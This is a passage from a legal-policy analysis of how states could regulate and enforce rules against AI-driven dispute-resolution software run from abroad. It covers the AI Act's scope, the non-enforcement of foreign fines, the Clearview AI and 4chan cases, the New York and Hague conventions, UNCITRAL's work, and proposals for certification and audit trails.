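Having a person make the final decision does not make dispute software low-risk, because point 8(a) covers systems that assist a human decision-maker. The first method could therefore work only on the territorial rule, where it conflicts with Recital 22, whose stated aim is to prevent circumvention. The Court of Justice also rejected a similar argument in SCHUFA, where the credit agency said that only the lender made a decision, but the test in that case was how strongly the lender drew on the score. An arbitrator in New York who signs AI drafts can claim to have weighed each one, and a European regulator will find it hard to prove otherwise.

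The method is also cheap. If a signer cost the leasing company €10 per award, the refusal rate at which the foreign route stops being worthwhile would fall only from 28.6% to 28.1% in the café example. Yew and colleagues note that people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice, so the signer may do little to protect the debtor. They recommend that lawmakers make clear that the Act still covers such arrangements.

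### Why courts do not collect foreign fines

If a regulator fines an operator that has no property in its territory, it needs a foreign court to collect the money, and foreign courts almost always refuse. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule for the US Supreme Court in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Courts apply the same rule to taxes and to most other claims that a state makes as a public authority.

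One justification for refusing to enforce a foreign fine is that the fine is an exercise of government power, which stops at the border unless the other country consents. In 1929 the American judge Learned Hand gave another, arguing that a court enforcing such claims selectively would have to decide whether a foreign government's policies deserved its help, which is a matter for diplomats. Both Hague conventions also cover only civil and commercial matters.

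The rule does not protect an operator from private claims. In Huntington v. Attrill (1892), the US Supreme Court asked whether a law's purpose was to punish an offence against the public or to give an injured person a remedy. In 2016, a federal appeals court applied that test to a French order against Alan Wofsy, a San Francisco art publisher who had reproduced photographs of Picasso's works despite a French court's ban. The court held that the €2 million he owed was not a fine, although it resembled a punishment, because it went to the owner of the rights. A person harmed by an automated decision could similarly win damages under the GDPR and try to collect them abroad, though few people would do so over a refused loan.

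### The fines against Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a company based in New York, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. European regulators found that this broke data protection law.

| Regulator | Fine | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
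| France, 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order; no known payment |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | £7.5 million | A tribunal annulled the fine in 2023; a higher tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025 |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches; no known payment |

Clearview has maintained that it has no place of business or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. In the British litigation, the Upper Tribunal held that the law does cover a foreign company that serves only foreign police forces, and it sent the case back to the lower tribunal. Even if the British regulator wins completely, an American court would not enforce its fine.

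Regulators have therefore looked for people they can reach. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, who could face arrest if they travelled to Europe. Sweden's regulator had more immediate success by pursuing a user, fining the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in 2021 for using Clearview's tool.

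American law has affected Clearview more. In a 2022 settlement of an Illinois case, the company agreed to stop selling most private companies anywhere in the United States access to its database. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement that gave the people in the photographs a claim to 23% of the company's value, a share then estimated at about $52 million.

Enforcement of the AI Act against dispute software may go the same way as these fines. The July 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over some AI systems but left those used in the administration of justice to national authorities. Under the Act, those authorities will generally be data protection regulators, the same bodies that Clearview has ignored.

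### Ofcom and 4chan

The British regulator Ofcom has a similar problem with 4chan, an American message board. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers foreign sites with a significant number of British users. In 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk from illegal content and received no answer. That October it fined the site £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to sixty days. In March 2026 it fined the site another £520,000, mostly because 4chan had no age checks.

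4chan has refused to pay. In August 2025 it and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that the demands violated the First Amendment and had no force in the United States. Ofcom replied that it is immune from suit there because it is a public body of a foreign state. No ruling seems to have settled whether its orders can have any effect in America.

Ofcom has a stronger power that does not depend on American judges. It can ask an English court to order internet providers to block a site, or payment and advertising firms to stop serving it. Ofcom does not appear to have sought such an order against 4chan. Some other foreign sites have blocked British visitors after Ofcom contacted them, which protects people in Britain without a fine.

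### American shield laws

Some American politicians want stronger protection against such orders. The SPEECH Act covers only defamation. In Congress, the No Censors on our Shores Act (2025) would keep foreign officials who censor Americans out of the country. The State Department used existing powers to similar effect in December 2025, when it barred former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners. Wyoming legislators proposed a GRANITE Act in 2026 that would stop state courts from enforcing foreign censorship orders and let the targets sue the foreign government. Neither bill appears to have become law.

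Such laws would add less than their supporters suggest. American courts already refuse to collect foreign fines, and the uniform acts on foreign judgments expressly exclude them. A state also could not remove a foreign government's immunity, because federal law governs it. The laws would mainly affect private judgments, which courts would otherwise consider, and regulators who might hesitate if they could be sued.

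A shield law would also not help a company collect in Europe. It could protect an American decision operator's bank account from a European regulator, but it could not make a Belgian judge enforce the operator's awards.

### What can a regulator do without a foreign court?

Svantesson argues that control over a market is the real source of a state's power online, and that a state can justifiably regulate a foreign company if it can take "market destroying measures" against the company's conduct. In 2024, after the social network X closed its Brazilian office and refused to obey court orders to suspend accounts, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge blocked the site nationwide. He also froze the local accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company with the same controlling shareholder. Within about six weeks X had paid its fines, appointed a legal representative and regained access. Brazil was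 a large market for X, and Starlink had money there. A small tribunal in a host state might have neither a market nor money in the regulating state to lose. Using Starlink's assets was also controversial, since it was a separate company.

A state that threatens to deny companies access to its market may drive them out altogether. Lancieri and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation, because rules strict enough to prevent evasion also divide the world into separate markets.

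A state can also require a local presence. From December 2027, foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU before they supply high-risk systems on the EU market. Svantesson objects that online business would become impossible if every country demanded this. The duty would also not apply to a tribunal that keeps its software abroad and sends only awards into the EU, since it supplies no system there.

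Payment firms are often easier to reach than the operator. In 2006 the United States prohibited gambling businesses from accepting payments for unlawful online bets and required banks to block them. PartyGaming, licensed in Gibraltar, left the American market, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day. Some rivals stayed and disguised their payments until American prosecutors charged their founders in 2011. For debt decisions, blocking payments would work best against a platform that collects by card or direct debit, and would be of little use once a court had ordered a bailiff to collect.

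The leasing company is more exposed than any of these operators. It owns the coffee machines in its customers' cafés, and in most countries a state that has fined a company can seize money that local debtors owe the company. A regulator could therefore collect unpaid rent directly from the cafés. This assumes that the leasing company itself broke the law. If an independent tribunal abroad runs the software, the tribunal is probably the deployer, and the company has only received an award.

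Duties on the person who uses the output would close that gap. An employer in Lyon that screens applicants with software in a host state is a deployer in the EU, so French regulators can act against it wherever the software runs. Such duties are probably the best available tool for decisions that never reach a court. For awards, a state could require everyone who applies for exequatur to declare whether software decided the case, and punish false declarations, since applicants already have to come to the local court to get the award enforced.

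The New York Convention limits a state's power to require the declaration. Under Article III a state may not impose substantially more onerous conditions on foreign awards than on domestic ones, so it would have to require the declaration for both. Article IV lists the documents that the applicant must supply, and a creditor could argue that a state may not add to the list. A judge who accepted that argument could still ask the applicant the question at the hearing, but an uncontested case may not have one.

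## What could states do together?

A state that required applicants to declare whether software had decided a case could be accused of breaching the New York Convention. States could prevent that dispute by agreeing on how to interpret the treaty. They could also use options already in the Hague Judgments Convention, or adopt common standards for AI in courts and tribunals. Most of this work is at an early stage, and no government seems to have formally proposed a treaty on machine-made decisions.

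### Reading the New York Convention differently

UNCITRAL can recommend an interpretation of the New York Convention without changing its text, as it did in July 2006. It advised that the treaty's reference to letters and telegrams is not a complete list, and that parties should be able to rely on Article VII, the provision on more generous national law, to have an arbitration agreement accepted. A court whose own law recognised agreements made by email could then enforce one without deciding what the drafters had meant in 1958.

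Such a recommendation does not bind judges, who can treat it as persuasive or ignore it. Under the general law of treaties, an interpretation agreed by all the parties carries great weight, but UNCITRAL has only 70 member states, while the New York Convention has 172 parties.

The Commission adopted another recommendation on 6 July 2026 (UNCITRAL, 2026). The text its working group on dispute settlement had approved advises courts not to refuse an award "on the sole ground that it is in electronic form" (UNCITRAL, *Recognition and enforcement of electronic arbitral awards*, 2025). The Commission also revised its model arbitration law. The approved draft lets a tribunal issue an electronic award if the parties agree or neither objects. The revisions take effect only where a legislature enacts them.

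These texts concern the form of an award and not who decided the case, so they leave open whether software can be an arbitrator. The changes could still help an operator with thousands of small claims, because electronic awards are cheaper to issue and deliver.

The July texts also cover electronic notices of arbitration, which could matter more to debtors who never respond. Under a December 2025 draft, a notice would count as delivered once it reached an electronic address that the recipient had designated for the purpose or the tribunal had authorised. A company could put such an address in its standard lease, and a café that stopped checking it might never learn of the claim. The secretariat also drafted a fallback for addresses the recipient regularly used, but asked whether it did enough to keep a party from missing the case.

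UNCITRAL could recommend that courts not refuse an award just because the arbitrator used AI, which would help companies that export decisions. It could instead recommend that courts read "award" as requiring a human who judged the merits. The leasing company would then fail at the outset in any court that followed the recommendation, even if the café never appeared. More modestly, UNCITRAL could confirm that courts may ask every applicant, domestic or foreign, whether software decided the case.

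The restrictive version would be harder to agree on. Both existing recommendations made enforcement easier, and the draft of the 2026 one cites the need to promote enforcement. UNCITRAL also works by consensus, so a few governments that wanted to host automated tribunals could hold up a restrictive text.

### Why an amendment is unlikely

In the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate, Ortolani doubts that states want to amend the New York Convention, by revising the 1958 text or adding a protocol, based on the working group's recent sessions. The arbitration scholar Albert Jan van den Berg drafted a replacement treaty in 2008, but no state took it up.

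An amendment would also bind only the states that ratified it. If half of the 172 parties ratified, it would apply between only about a quarter of the possible pairs of states. A state that ratified would still owe the original obligations to those that had not. A host state that earned money from machine-made awards would have no reason to ratify, so the amendment would have least effect on the awards it was meant to stop.

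### What governments asked UNCITRAL to do

UNCITRAL has studied AI in dispute resolution for several years without drafting rules on it. In 2025 it asked governments which uses of AI it should address. The *Compilation of responses* (2026) shows little agreement even on whether UNCITRAL should act.

| State | Answer on AI in dispute resolution |
|---|---|
| United States | None of the listed topics |
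| Switzerland | None; doubts that UNCITRAL is the right body, but if it acts, it should concentrate on disclosure, oversight and enforcement |
| Belgium | None; prefers the Council of Europe, because fundamental rights are at stake |
| Germany | Rules or good practice on disclosure and accountability, and conditions for using AI, such as a specific agreement between the parties |
| Spain | Disclosure, human oversight and accountability |
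| Colombia | Disclosure and human responsibility; AI as an autonomous decision-maker should be excluded |
| Algeria | AI should never decide alone, but its use should not be a ground for refusing enforcement |

Germany and Spain both chose AI decision-makers as a suitable topic for UNCITRAL, but that does not mean they favour using them. Algeria's answer contains a tension that any common rule would have to resolve. If courts may never refuse an award because of AI, keeping humans in charge would require some sanction other than refusal.

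Delegates at a colloquium in New York in February 2026 debated the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator at length, according to *Participating in UNCITRAL working group II* (Siboe, 2026). Sapna Jhangiani, an appeal judge at the Dubai International Financial Centre Courts, argued there that AI can mimic legal reasoning but does not reason, and so must stay under meaningful human control.

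The secretariat then suggested in UNCITRAL's *Work programme of the Commission* (2026) that it continue to monitor AI tools in arbitration and mediation. The Commission agreed in July, according to *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) by ICLRC, a Russian research centre that attended as an observer. The working group will turn to remote hearings instead. Its recommendation on electronic awards, a relatively uncontroversial subject, took two years from mandate to adoption, so a recommendation on AI before 2028 seems unlikely.

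Work on online platforms has gone somewhat further. A group of experts that began as a collaboration between UNCITRAL and Hong Kong's Department of Justice has proposed standards for how dispute-resolution platforms are governed and how they conduct each case. Common standards could cover decisions that never come before a court, such as a marketplace's decision to refund a buyer from a seller's balance. But the standards would probably be voluntary, at least at first.

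UNCITRAL's usual work also leaves out many of the people most exposed to automated decisions. Germany doubted that UNCITRAL's mandate covers consumer disputes, and ICLRC reports the same concern about UNCITRAL's other digital projects. A new text could help a business such as the café but might not help a consumer with an unpaid phone bill.

### Opting out under the Hague Judgments Convention

Article 18 of the Hague Judgments Convention already lets a state with a strong interest in not applying the treaty to "a specific matter" exclude that matter by declaration. The declaration must define the matter clearly and precisely and be no broader than necessary. Andorra has excluded judgments against employees, and the EU has excluded non-residential leases of property in the EU. No state seems to have excluded judgments produced by software.

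It is uncertain whether a state could exclude automated judgments under Article 18. Article 2 uses the word "matters" for subjects such as defamation and insolvency, which suggests that Article 18 covers a case's subject, not how a court decided it. Andorra's exclusion depends partly on who the debtor is, which gives some support to a wider reading. A state could avoid the problem by excluding a whole subject, such as consumer credit, but that would also exclude judgments by human judges and might be broader than necessary.

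If a state uses Article 18 to exclude a matter, other treaty states also need not apply the treaty to that state's judgments on the matter. If the EU excluded judgments that no human judge had considered, Latvia's automated debt decisions would still circulate inside the EU under EU rules, but they would lose the treaty's protection in the United Kingdom. Governments that are automating their own courts therefore have a reason not to make such an exclusion.

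Article 29 lets a state refuse treaty relations with another member, so that the convention has no effect between the two. An existing member has twelve months to object after it receives notice that a new state has joined, and a joining state can object to existing members when it ratifies. No state seems to have used this power yet, but objections under other Hague treaties are common. Germany objected when India joined the 1961 Apostille Convention, which simplifies the authentication of public documents, and India objected to China's joining in 2023.

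An objection would block all judgments from a host state whose courts were known to let software decide contested cases, including those made by its human judges. The time limit is also a serious weakness, because a country could join with ordinary courts and automate them two years later, when existing members could no longer object. Existing members could still make an Article 18 declaration at any time, though a late one does not affect judgments from cases already under way.

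Both tools remove only the duty to enforce under the treaty. A creditor could still rely on the enforcing state's domestic law, which the state would have to tighten separately. The leasing company could also avoid both tools by getting an arbitral award, because the New York Convention has no similar provisions. Its reservations do not let a state exclude awards because of how the tribunal decided them.

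### Certificates, disclosure and audit trails

A different approach would give judges better information about how a decision was made. López Rodríguez proposes an international certifying body, which would suit this purpose, and wants common standards to start from the EU AI Act and the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Software that assists judges should also produce results that people can explain.

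The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted an ethical charter on AI in courts in 2018. In 2020 it published a study on whether a scheme to certify AI tools for courts was feasible. In 2023 it adopted an assessment tool that courts and developers can use to check a system against the charter. This check is less demanding than certification by an outside body.

If certificates existed, a Dutch judge could learn that an independent body had tested the software behind a foreign judgment. That would partly address Härmand's worry that judges cannot find out what role AI played. Testing could also expose gross errors. In Michigan, the MiDAS system accused thousands of unemployed people of benefit fraud, and 93% of its alerts were false, according to López Rodríguez.

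But a certificate describes the software, and the objections that have succeeded in court concern what happened in a particular case. A certified tool could have produced the same invented authorities that the Quebec arbitrator cited. Software also changes quickly. The AAA's July 2026 release notes alone listed several corrected faults, so a certificate might soon describe an outdated version.

In the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate, Ast proposes that the tribunal in each dispute keep an audit trail showing which tools it used, for what purpose, with which prompts, and how a human checked the results. In Quebec, such a record might have shown whether the arbitrator reached a decision before adding the false citations, as he maintained. It would help a losing party prove how the tribunal used its tools, which usually stays hidden, though tribunals could object that disclosing prompts reveals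 their deliberations. A dishonest arbitrator could also record checks that never happened.

Ast also wants several independent models to analyse the same case, with the tribunal relying on a result only if they agree. He compares this to a panel of three arbitrators, whose individual biases may cancel out. The benefit depends on how independent the models are. Suppose three models each choose between two possible outcomes and get one case in ten wrong. If their errors are unrelated, all three will agree on the wrong outcome in one case in a thousand. If they learned from similar data and always make the same mistakes, they will all agree on the wrong outcome in one case in ten.

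The simplest kind of disclosure might need no new treaty. Under Article 12 of the Hague Judgments Convention, a court can document its judgment on a form that the Hague Conference recommends and publishes. The conference could add a question about whether a human judge considered the merits. The European Commission could amend the certificate that accompanies judgments inside the EU in the same way. These forms would help even when the debtor raises no objection, because the judge asked to enforce the judgment would see the answer in the file. However, the Hague form is optional, and a court that let a judge sign drafts unread could still answer that a human had decided.

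### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. It requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including the independence of courts and access to justice, when public authorities use AI. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have effective procedural safeguards. States can apply the convention's main obligations directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies' use of AI by other means.

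The convention cannot enter into force until five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, ratify it. A year after it opened for signature, it had more than a dozen signatories, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, but had not entered into force.

The convention does not mention the enforcement of foreign decisions or forbid machine-made ones. It would probably affect exported decisions mainly through public policy. A judge who refused to enforce a machine-made judgment could cite it, much as French judges could rely on the bribery treaty in corruption cases. The argument would be much weaker for an arbitral award, because a private tribunal does not normally act for a public authority and the convention permits automated decisions with safeguards.

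### The Hague Conference's other projects

The Hague Conference could address the recognition of AI-made judgments more directly than any other body, since it manages both Hague treaties. Its current digital work mostly concerns other subjects. According to UNCITRAL, the Conference convened expert groups in autumn 2026 on central bank digital currencies and digital tokens. It also planned a joint session with UNCITRAL in Vienna that November on digital platforms, payments and assets used as collateral, with a follow-up meeting in The Hague in January 2027. The platform work could eventually touch on automated decisions, but neither body seems to have a project on enforcing them abroad.

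### Whose standards, and at what cost?

Uniform rules could make access to foreign courts depend on accepting one region's choices. López Rodríguez's starting points are both European, and the EU has postponed its own high-risk rules. Other countries would have good reason to hesitate before adopting untried rules. In its answers to UNCITRAL, Guatemala asked for guidelines on access for countries with limited money, although it also wanted certification.

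Certification could also favour large operators. If it cost €400,000, the top estimate Yew and colleagues cite for complying with the AI Act, a company with five thousand claims would pay €80 per claim. In the café example, this would lower the refusal rate at which the foreign route stops being worthwhile from 28.6% to 24.5%. An arbitration centre with two hundred claims would pay €2,000 per claim, as much as the debt itself.

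A common rule requiring a human to decide every case would have similar drawbacks. It would protect debtors from unreliable software, but could stop a café with a broken machine from bringing a claim too small to cover an arbitrator's fee. The rule would also conflict with what Latvia and other states already do in their own courts.

A narrower rule might be easier to agree on. States could accept automated decisions if the defendant received proper notice and could have a human hear the case at little or no cost. The European payment order already works roughly this way, although a debtor who objects may face the costs of an ordinary trial. Such a rule would not tie anyone to a technical standard that might soon be out of date, and undisputed small claims would stay cheap.

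A right to a human hearing would do little for debtors who never respond, because they have to claim it. The Court of Justice reached the same conclusion about payment orders in Bondora, and required that courts be able to check consumer contracts on their own initiative. To protect silent debtors, states would have to agree on a similar check for foreign decisions, which would bring back some of the cost that automation had removed.
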